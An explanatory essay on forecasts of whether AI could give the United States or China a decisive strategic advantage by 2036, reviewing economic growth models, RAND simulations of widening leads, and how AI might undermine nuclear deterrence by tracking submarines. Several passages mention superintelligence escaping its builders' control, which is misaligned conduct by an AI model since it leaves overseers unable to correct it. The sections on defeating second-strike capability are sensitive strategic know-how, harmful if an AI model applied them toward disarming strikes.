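# When AI could shift the balance between great powers: how forecasters judge a ten-year horizon

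## What forecasters mean by a strategic advantage

In late 2026, governments and research institutes are trying to judge whether artificial intelligence (AI) could change the balance of power between the United States and China by about 2036. These two countries dominate the field so much that Adam Segal calls the AI world bipolar in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Analysts disagree about whether either country will gain a lasting advantage from AI that the other cannot match, and whether that could happen in two years, in ten or not at all.

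AI might give a country a strategic advantage by doing skilled work. The country could then turn money into labour by buying chips, and the size of its population would matter less. The same systems could help design weapons. They could also do the research that produces better AI, which could in turn speed up further research. Analysts call this process an intelligence explosion, and a country that reached that point first might pull ahead of all the others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

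The disagreement is partly about technology, but a good deal of it arises because writers use "advantage" to mean very different things.

### Grades of advantage

In the broadest sense, a strategic advantage is a lead that lets one state get outcomes from a rival great power that it could not get before. Having more power is not enough. Mateusz, who writes under that single name and did this work at the research group Convergence Analysis, points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The United States was stronger than its opponents but still failed to get the political results it wanted, though Iraq is debatable because the invasion did remove Saddam Hussein. None of those opponents came close to China in wealth or arms. A better army or a larger economy is therefore the lowest grade of advantage. It may win a state better terms in a negotiation, or better odds in a war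 that would do it great harm, but the rival can still refuse its demands.

Two higher grades of advantage come from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of an AI data company. One of them, "subnuclear dominance", would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that keeps nuclear-armed states from attacking one another. The paper's examples include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's critical infrastructure. The victim of such an attack might quickly lose a conventional war, but its nuclear missiles would still work, so the attacker would have to avoid provoking their use.

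A "strategic monopoly" would remove that limit. The leading state might find its rival's submarines in a "transparent ocean", locate every mobile missile launcher, or shoot down any missiles the rival fired back. It could then decide the rival's fate. Hendrycks and his co-authors list these as possibilities and give no dates.

The strongest term in the debate is an older one, "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means technological and other advantages large enough to allow "complete world domination". The term covers an advantage over everyone, whereas a strategic monopoly is defined by the nuclear balance between states. Bostrom also connected it with a permanent world order under a single decision-maker.

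In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale offers a definition that is easier to test than world domination. An actor has such an advantage if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own, while its own development continues. Bostrom deliberately left willingness out of his definition, and including it can change whether an actor qualifies. pimpale writes that from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers argued for a preventive war on the Soviet Union, but President Eisenhower recoiled from the expected deaths. The United States therefore lacked the will to use its bombers that way, regardless of what they could have achieved.

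RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* adds an economic counterpart, a lead that feedback keeps widening until the follower cannot restore the balance in time.

Each higher grade of military advantage roughly includes the ones below it. A state with a strategic monopoly, for example, could do everything that subnuclear dominance allows. A forecast for a lower grade therefore gives only an upper limit on the probability of the higher ones. Someone who gives American military superiority in 2036 a 75% chance could consistently give an American strategic monopoly 50% or 0.1%.

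One country can lead militarily while another leads economically. In *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 447 experts for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Nearly three-quarters expected the United States to be the leading military power in 2036, while 58% expected China to be the top economic power. Only 7% expected the United States to be the world's dominant power. And 70% thought China would try to take Taiwan by force within the decade. Many of them also expected the American military to be the strongest, so they did not think that would be enough to deter China. The questions concerned power in general, so the figures don't estimate AI's effect on it.

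### Arrival, lead, conversion and response

For any of these grades, the question about 2036 has four parts: when the AI arrives, how far ahead one state is, how long that state takes to turn the AI into power, and how its rival responds. A forecaster who answers one part often leaves the others open.

The arrival date is the date when a stated AI capability first exists, and forecasters define that capability differently. In the Atlantic Council's survey, Aylward and colleagues defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across any task. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tracks a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, which is the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach that milestone years before any system met the Atlantic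 Council's definition of AGI, so forecasts of the two dates can differ without contradicting each other.

A lead is the time by which one state's best AI is ahead of its rival's. American labs are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, according to The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Whether that is a lot depends on the pace of progress. If an AI went from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks, the leader could reach technologies that were otherwise decades away before its rival caught up. If the same progress took months or years, several projects might get there at about the same time. pimpale expects this slower progress from AI built on today's language models, which would make a decisive advantage less likely.

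The next consideration is conversion time, the time between having an AI capability and having usable economic or military power from it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and considers what the United States or China could do with it. It concludes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The state would have to apply AGI to specific valuable tasks at a cost competitive with other methods, and sometimes the conversion would prove unworkable. *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay that RAND also carries, argues that AI breakthroughs spread rapidly to rivals, so a government has only a short time to build something durable on them before they spread.

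A country can develop an AI capability first and still be second to field a weapon based on it. Suppose an American lab reaches some capability in January 2029 and a Chinese lab reaches it in September. If the American armed forces need three years to field the weapon and the Chinese forces need two, China will have it in September 2031 and the United States in January 2032.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if a state sees a rival pursuing a strategic monopoly, it will sabotage the project through covert cyberattacks or, at the extreme, physical strikes on data centres. They argue that the AI powers already face this mutual threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Mateusz makes a related point by separating claims that advocates of an American race for AI tend to treat as one. Even if an AI that confers a decisive advantage is possible in principle, the United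 States may not be able to build one soon enough to justify the investment, and trying may not remain its best course after China has hindered the project, copied it or struck first.

States may even react before the capability exists. In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. States can act on that expectation whether or not it is correct.

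### Medians and conditional forecasts

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so careful forecasters give a probability distribution over dates, with some probability reserved for "never". For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2032 and 70% by the end of 2036. The remaining 30% covers later dates and the chance that it never arrives. Her median is the end of 2032, meaning she thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then. She doesn't especially expect it in 2032 itself, though people often misread a median that way.

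Now suppose she adds that, if AGI arrives by the end of 2036, there is a 30% chance that one state will have subnuclear dominance by then. This is a conditional forecast: it covers only the cases in which AGI does arrive in time. If she thinks such dominance impossible without AGI, her overall forecast is the product of the two numbers:

chance of dominance by 2036 = 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, or 21%.

A journalist could accurately summarise her view as "2032", "30%" or "21%", but only "21%" would answer the planner's question.

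Early in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland shifted his by a similar amount. These are arrival dates for a single milestone, so a planner cannot infer a lead or a conversion time from them. Many leaders of the top AI labs believe that models will keep improving at predictable rates as developers add data and computing power. If they are right, Segal writes, superintelligence could come within three to five years. He gives no probability that they are right and notes that other researchers are more sceptical, so planners cannot rely on his forecast for a date.

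### Three doctrines

Forecasters' estimates usually reflect a broader view of where AI is heading. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts the public statements of researchers, executives and analysts into the dominance, extinction and replacement doctrines. Two of its four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, and the paper ends with a call for international controls. The classification is usable, but it comes from people with a position in the debate.

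Believers in the dominance doctrine hold that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. They argue that once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, human researchers will no longer limit the pace. Whoever has the best systems will also improve them fastest, so even a small lead would grow. The leader would then apply the same systems to military technology until it could disarm its rivals easily and at little risk to itself. Some in this camp expect superintelligence as early as 2026 to 2029. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* did much to spread the idea, thinks it plausible that a lead of only months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid. The argument holds only if superintelligence arrives early, the lead grows, the leader quickly turns it into military power,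 rivals respond too late, and the builders keep control of their systems.

The extinction camp rejects that last assumption. Its members largely accept the dominance account of how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become. But they expect superintelligence to arrive before anyone has worked out how to make it follow its operators' goals, and they expect this to lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. On this view, neither the United States nor China gains the advantage. Their rivalry still matters because it gives both a reason to cut corners on safety.

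The replacement doctrine is closest to the view that AI will spread gradually, through economies and from one country to another. Its adherents expect AI to take over many human tasks and do them faster and more cheaply, while the economic and political order stays recognisable. They expect states to remain separate, with no new weapon that lets one prevail over all the others. Most also expect slower progress. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when the paper came out, has spoken of "years, if not decades" before AGI. This is the loosest of the three groups, and it excludes only the top of the scale. Even if the doctrine is exactly right, a country could still gain a far stronger economy or a better army from AI.

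Amadori and colleagues concede that many experts do not fit a single category. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, appears in all three. He has written that democracies might turn a temporary lead into a durable advantage, and has described AI taking over most work within a broadly familiar order. He has also put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, including one caused by deliberate misuse, at 10% to 25%.

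The doctrines are more useful for describing positions in particular disputes than for labelling people. The dominance and extinction camps agree about how fast AI will progress but disagree about control, so rapid progress wouldn't show which of them is right. It would count against anyone in the replacement camp who relies on AGI being decades away, but much less against others in that camp who expect capable AI soon and doubt that it will lead to power over a rival.

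### Why ten years

Many of these forecasts stop at 2035 or 2036 because armed forces buy equipment slowly. The United States chose the design of its F-35 fighter in 2001, and the Marine Corps declared the first squadron ready for combat in 2015. A planner who decides in 2026 what to develop is choosing the equipment the country will have in the later 2030s, and needs some idea of what the world will be like then.

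Surveys habitually look about ten years ahead. The Atlantic Council repeats its survey every year with a ten-year horizon, and Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, chose 2035 for a CFR survey whose respondents said they had little certainty over such a span. Forecasters claim less for the date than readers sometimes do. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) treats foresight as preparation for many possible futures, on the grounds that nobody can predict the actual one.

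The ten-year horizon is a convention, and it ends in 2036 because that is ten years from 2026, not because of any evidence about AI. The cut-off can distort the answers. Two forecasters whose median dates for AGI are 2035 and 2037 nearly agree, but only the first will say that AGI is more likely than not within the period. A forecaster may also be right that a capability will arrive within the decade, but if it arrives in 2034 and takes three years to convert into a strategic advantage, the balance of power in 2036 will look much as it did before.

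## Models of whether a lead grows or fades

A lead in AI that exists in 2026 will affect the balance of power in 2036 only if it lasts that long or turns into something larger. Amadori and colleagues report that people who hold the dominance doctrine expect such a lead to grow at an increasing rate. Several writers have tried to work out under what conditions that would happen.

### What a seven-month lead is worth

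Suppose an American lab is seven months ahead of a Chinese lab, which is within the range some analysts give for the real gap, and both advance at the same pace. The American lab's AI then becomes good enough to speed up its research tenfold. Over the next seven months, the American lab makes as much progress as it would have made in 70 months at the old pace, while the Chinese lab only reaches the point where the American speed-up began. Measured at the old pace, the American lead has grown from seven months to 70, or nearly six years.

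What happens next depends on whether and when the Chinese lab speeds up too. If it now gets the same tenfold speed-up, the distance stays at 70 months of progress at the old pace, which the lab can now cover in seven months. If it never speeds up, the distance keeps growing. If it had sped up on the same day as its rival, perhaps by stealing the American model, the distance would never have grown.

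| When the Chinese lab speeds up | Distance 14 months after the American speed-up, in months of old-pace progress | Time the Chinese lab needs to cover that distance |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | 7 | 0.7 months, or about three weeks |
| Seven months later | 70 | 7 months |
| Never | 133 | 133 months, or about 11 years |

The popular calculation that a tenfold speed-up makes a seven-month lead worth 70 months is correct only if the leader keeps the speed-up to itself for all seven months. Most of the debate since 2019 has been about whether the leader could do that.

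### Leads of years and leads of months

Daniel Kokotajlo applied this kind of arithmetic to world power in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), some years before his forecasts for the AI Futures Project. For the sake of argument, he accepted the future that the AI researcher Paul Christiano expected, which was something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects advancing side by side. Kokotajlo argued that even then there was a chance of 30% or more that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

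His main premise is that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance against the whole world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, and everything now happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough.

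Kokotajlo uses a toy model to argue that a project can extend its lead without out-inventing the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project can use every public innovation plus the ones it has kept secret. The leader has the most secrets, so it works and adds new secrets slightly faster than the runner-up, and its lead grows even though the rest of the world invents far more in total. The secrets need to last only a few years. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four more years to build a bomb. The leader also would not have to sell its technology to survive, since DeepMind was then losing something like a billion dollars a year at its parent company's expense.

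Kokotajlo's illustration is weaker than he suggests. He imagines that leaks and spying cut a one-year lead to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But his multipliers of 10 and 100 make six months equivalent to five to 50 years. A six-month lead reaches 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could give an advantage similar to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. He credits the coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than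 3,000 tanks.

At ten times the old pace, two or three years would bring as much progress as 20 or 30 years did before. For a four-month lead to be worth that much, progress would have to be 60 to 90 times as fast. Aschenbrenner has a different argument for his claim about "mere months". In a rapid intelligence explosion, he argues, a few months might separate AI of roughly human level from AI well beyond it, and the stronger systems might disable a rival's forces by hacking before anyone had built a new weapon. The Gulf War is no evidence for this claim about what such systems could do on their own, because the coalition won with weapons it had already built and learned to use.

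### Spies, imitators and a follower who speeds up

Kokotajlo later withdrew part of his argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind.

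Now suppose that only 10% of the leader's new ideas are its own and the other 90% are public. The cars then get most of their acceleration from a strong wind that blows on both. The distance between them grows a little, but the time between them shrinks dramatically. This case is close to the top row of the table above. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the 20th century.

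He still thought that short leads were common and could be enough for a decisive advantage in a fast-moving world. He thought a single company would probably gain such an advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also quoted Christiano as agreeing that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, though Christiano doubted that a company could. This difference matters for the United States and China because a country that is home to many of the leading labs produces far more of the progress it depends on than any one company does, so less of its acceleration comes from outside progress that also helps its rival.

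It is also unclear whether a lead in ideas or a lead in time counts. When a reader suggested that the ability to win might depend on ideas and not on time, Kokotajlo allowed that it might. Both probably matter. In a war fought tomorrow, the side with much better weapons has the advantage, even if the other side would soon have had them too. But if the leader needs two years to build the weapons, a rival three weeks behind will have the same designs long before the weapons are in service.

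Theft is the quickest way for a follower to speed up. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that security at American labs was so poor that China could easily steal their key algorithms, which he thought might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. He warned that China could also steal a finished model and start its own intelligence explosion, and that it might overtake the United States if it took fewer precautions. He thought China could outbuild the United States too, since in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. His case for a decisive American lead therefore depends on better security than he believed the labs had.

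*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a follower may be able to catch up without spies. If each further improvement takes more computing power and data than the last, catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward. The follower can also use distillation, training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. But stolen or distilled models help only a country with the skill to run and improve them.

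A follower that relies on copying has less left to copy as it gets closer to the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's study of agreements to pause AI development, models the follower's monthly progress as the sum of its own research and a fixed fraction, about 11%, of the remaining capability gap. In this model, 81% of the follower's progress at the start comes from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, or 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader.

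Gan took the 12 months from an AI Futures Project scenario and fitted the equation to it, so that number is an input to the model. The 4.4 months is a result, and it suggests that a follower's own computing power matters a great deal once it can gain no more by copying.

In Gan's model, the gap in capability can also grow while the lag in time stays constant. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to cover this distance, and covers the second half in the last three. At the start, a six-month lag amounts to about 6% of the whole distance. If the follower retraced the leader's path exactly six months late, Gan's equations imply that it would have covered only 29% when the leader finished, a gap of 71%.

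The two countries may also speed each other up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics. Progress amplifies itself if each improvement in AI leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, but the effect dies away if it leads to less than one. In one illustrative scenario, every bloc is below one on its own, but improvements passing between the leading blocs raise the combined number to about 1.15. Neither country could easily get far ahead in that scenario, and a country that cut off the exchange would slow its own progress too.

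### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also turn a temporary lead in AI into a lasting economic one. Tom Davidson argues this in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), though he calls the argument speculative. He considers only whether one economy could come to produce nearly everything, leaving military action aside.

Under ordinary exponential growth it could not. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century. AGI might change this by letting a country turn its output into more labour, in the form of chips and robots, which would produce more output and so more labour again. Davidson thinks growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. He uses this equation:

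output after t years = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the pace. The growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so the larger economy always grows faster. If two blocs start with 60% and 40% of world output, and k is set so that they initially grow at 6% and 4% a year, the larger bloc has 69% of the total after ten years, 86% after 15 and 93% after 16. In year 17 the formula gives it infinite output, so the equation can describe growth only until physical limits take over. Most of the divergence comes near the end, and the larger bloc gains only nine percentage points in the first ten years.

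Davidson adds that the leader needs more than half of world output, because countries trade and the rest of the world could form a bloc against it. A leader with 25%, roughly the American share, would lose to the other 75%. Davidson thinks AI could take the United States to about 70%, by analogy with Britain, whose share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. (An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would take it from 1:3 to 8:3.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

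No country is self-sufficient either. If the United States tried to make advanced chips alone, output would at first fall severely. Davidson replies that a country might accept that loss, or decouple gradually, if it expected to grow fast enough to recover soon.

The objection he takes most seriously is diffusion. The leader has to discover each technology, while others can copy it by taking apart a robot or training on an AI model's answers, which is hard to prevent. Trade would make this worse, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell AI that told German workers how to build better robots in German factories, and those robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales across the whole economy.

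Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. He also suggests that a country far ahead on Earth could make its lead permanent by claiming the solar system's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches this planet.

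Forethought gives no date for any of this, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. The argument does help with a ten-year forecast by showing that a country could be on course for overwhelming economic dominance while the figures still looked unremarkable.

### RAND's model of two blocs

Davidson's argument leaves open whether diffusion or feedback would be stronger. The economist Tobias Sytsma built RAND's model of decisive economic advantage to find the conditions under which each is stronger. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap, T, is how much better the leader's technology is. The deployment gap, D, is how much more widely the leader uses AI in its economy. The hardware gap, H, is how much more computing capacity the leader has to run AI.

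Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of a ratio. Zero means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The gaps change according to three equations:

yearly change in T = φ + λ₁T + β × (the smaller of D and H)

yearly change in D = ξ + ρT + λ₂D − τ × (the amount by which D exceeds H)

yearly change in H = ψ + μY + λ₃H

The symbols φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, an outside boost that lasts a set number of months and then fades. The three λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. When λ is negative, the gap shrinks because followers copy technology and build their own data centres. A value of −0.14 would halve the gap in about five years. A positive λ₁ means that the technology gap grows on its own because better technology produces still better technology, as in an intelligence explosion.

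The remaining terms connect the gaps. A country that uses AI more widely learns from doing so and improves its technology (β), and better technology is easier to deploy (ρ). If the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, the shortage limits deployment (τ). A richer country can spend more on hardware (μ). Y, the income gap, equals T + D when investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful.

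To tell whether the gaps will close, Sytsma removes the head start and asks what the feedback does on its own. With plentiful hardware, a lead fades if the blocs pass two tests:

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0

λ₁ × λ₂ > β × ρ

The first condition requires the forces that shrink the technology and deployment gaps to outweigh any that enlarge them. The second requires imitation to be stronger than the loop in which deployment improves technology and technology increases deployment. If either condition fails, even a small lead grows.

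Sytsma's example of a "scaling wall", where AI progress stalls, passes easily. Both λ values are −0.25, so their product is 0.0625, while β × ρ is only 0.005. His "stable gap" example fails when hardware is unlimited, and the lead grows, because the λ values are −0.15 and their product is 0.0225, while β × ρ is 0.08. When hardware is scarce, however, it limits deployment, and the second test becomes λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ) > β × μ. The same example now passes, at 0.015 against 0.010, so the lead fades. But if the leader reinvests enough of its extra income in hardware, the shortage holds back the follower and protects the lead.

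### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted three, six, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. Each run covered 20 years. He paid particular attention to runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which would require the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster over the 20 years.

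| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows, but income gap is below 100-fold at year 20 | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
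| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs however long the head start was, because the tests for whether a lead grows or fades do not include the head start. A longer head start only gives the feedback a larger initial lead to amplify, so more of the growing leads become extreme within 20 years.

Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had self-reinforcing technology (a positive λ₁), and these took about ten years on average to get there. The other 4%, 82 runs, took longer. In 80 of them the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware, and in the other two the loop between deployment and technology was enough to produce the gap.

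In the RAND study, Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent a 100-fold gap. Sytsma took the runs that had reached that gap, restarted them from the moment the gap passed fivefold, and changed the parameters to represent a policy. Under "full-stack denial", the follower obstructs the leader's research, chip supply and reinvestment together. The strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 92.8% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 11.5% of the runs with it. When it failed in the runs with self-reinforcing technology, it delayed the gap by 1.3 years on average. Starting earlier raised the success rate in those runs to about 25%. A milder policy of keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevented the gap in only 19.3% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology and 0.8% of the runs with it, even at full strength.

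### How much rests on the assumptions

The percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the model's inputs, so they aren't estimates of how likely a lead is to grow or fade. Sytsma drew λ₁ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the range is positive. Given the other ranges, a lead with a positive λ₁ always fails the test, whether hardware is scarce or plentiful. About 62.5% of the runs were therefore bound to diverge. The lead faded in rather more than half of the remaining runs.

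The effect on the main result is large. Roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λ₁, and 1,942 of those (about 78%) reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 did (between 5% and 6%). At those rates, someone who gave self-reinforcing technology a 10% chance instead of 62.5% would expect a 100-fold gap in about 13% of runs, compared with 51% in Sytsma's sample. The right weighting depends on whether AI is speeding up AI research and how much of any speed-up stays with the leader, which the simulations can't establish.

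The top of the λ₁ range is also questionable. Sytsma assumed that automation would make the leader's software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the extra progress would remain after imitation. These assumptions imply that the logarithmic gap would grow by about 0.5 each year. In the equations, though, λ₁ multiplies the existing gap, so a λ₁ of 0.5 produces that growth only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Above that ratio, the model makes the gap grow faster than the estimate justifies.

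The λ values also stay fixed for 20 years, but Burtsev shows why they might change. In his model, the reproduction number is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. As AI nears the limits of a given approach, research gets harder faster than the feedback can compensate, and the number falls below one. An intelligence explosion can therefore start and then end. The leader would reach the hard problems first, while the follower still had easier ones to solve. A new scientific idea could restart the process, but Burtsev has no measurements that would show how long any episode might last. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, some of the gaps that widen endlessly in his model would instead settle at a very large but finite size.

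Another assumption is that AGI can replace human labour perfectly, so an economy can grow by adding AI without running short of people. Sytsma shows in an appendix that if it can't, extra AI adds less to output while people still do much of the work, and a lead in AI takes longer to become a lead in income. A decisive economic advantage remains possible, but the timing in the main results is probably too fast for an economy that still needs many human workers. The model also leaves out alliances, military responses and any loss of control over the AI.

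Denial fails against an intelligence explosion in this model partly because Sytsma gave it little power over λ₁, the parameter that drives one. Even the strongest version of denial lowers λ₁ by only 0.06, while positive values of λ₁ run up to 0.50. He also assumes that the follower imposes denial on the leader. If the United States leads, China would have to restrict American research and hardware, whereas the chip controls now in force are American. The 92.8% success rate is of little use to a planner in Beijing unless China can impose such restrictions.

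During a 24-month head start, the leader receives an outside boost to technology, deployment and hardware at the same time, and at the top of the range each ends up about seven times the follower's. The length of a head start therefore doesn't measure how many months ahead one country's AI is, and the table can't be used to look up the consequences of a seven-month American lead.

In about 28% of runs, the lead grew but stayed short of a 100-fold gap. In these runs, the leader's income after 20 years averaged only 1.3 times the follower's. RAND counts them as decisive economic advantages because the gap is widening and nothing in the model will close it, but in 2036 they would look like ordinary competition between two large economies.

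The model also counts years from the arrival of AGI rather than from 2026. If AGI arrived at the end of 2028, the average run with self-reinforcing technology would reach a 100-fold gap around the end of 2038. If it arrived in 2033, a forecast ending in 2036 would cover only the first three years of the process, when the blocs might still be close together and the follower would have its best chance to respond.

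## Turning AI capability into power over a nuclear-armed rival

RAND's simulations compare the incomes of two blocs, but a country 100 times richer than a nuclear-armed rival could still lose its largest cities if it invaded. To gain power over that rival, it would have to use its AI to develop sensors and weapons, and train its forces to use them. If AGI arrived in 2030 and this work took eight years, the country would gain its advantage in 2038. It would gain it in 2035 if either AGI arrived three years earlier or the work took three years less.

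### Five mechanisms and a condition

In *Superpowers and AGI*, CNAS proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China. Three are faster economic growth, new military capabilities, and much greater influence over the information that people around the world receive. The other two could easily reduce a state's power: large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society and preserve social cohesion.

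A very capable system could still fail CNAS's condition that AGI must do valuable tasks cost-effectively. For example, an AGI might analyse sonar recordings as well as 1,000 trained naval officers. If the navy had only enough underwater microphones to keep 50 officers busy, most of that ability would go unused, and the navy would do better to buy more microphones.

### The hardest test

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to explain why it matters so much. North Korea has 7% of the US population and a minuscule economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been helpless against a determined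 great power unless it had a great-power ally. North Korea's own weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite its far larger arsenal, has not even persuaded it to stop building them.

Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. In such an auction, the side that cares more can outbid a richer one. If he is right, an economic boom or a better army would give a state little power over its rival's vital interests unless the state could also prevent nuclear retaliation.

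In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give two conditions for superintelligence to provide a decisive military advantage. It must undermine nuclear deterrence, and it must advance military capability so abruptly that rivals have no time to build their own superintelligence or interfere. Katzke and Futerman assume both conditions for the sake of argument, to show that a race would be dangerous even on its advocates' premises.

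Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to meet both conditions. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, he thinks superintelligent systems would use sensors to find a rival's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. LawAI's commentators are unsure whether he is right.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways a state could protect itself from a rival's nuclear retaliation. It could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, cut the communications the rival would use to order retaliation, or build missile defences good enough to stop what the rival fired back.

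### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find when they are on submarines. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and nuclear-powered ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Winter-Levy thinks the most plausible role for AI is to combine faint traces from thousands of sensors. The sensors might include sonar, detectors for the magnetic disturbance around a steel hull, and satellites used to look for wakes on the surface.

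According to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), a country would have to build a large constellation of radar satellites, probably a second constellation that uses lasers, and a fleet of underwater drones to track a rival's submarines. The lasers could find a submarine within 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather. The drones are necessary because satellites would locate a submarine only now and then, and an attacker has to know where every submarine is at the same moment. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

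Pimpale thinks that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike a realistic possibility by the mid-2030s. Tom Stefanick, whose work Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. Pimpale bases the earlier date on a forecast of falling costs, so it is closer to when a country might be able to afford the necessary systems than to when it would finish building them.

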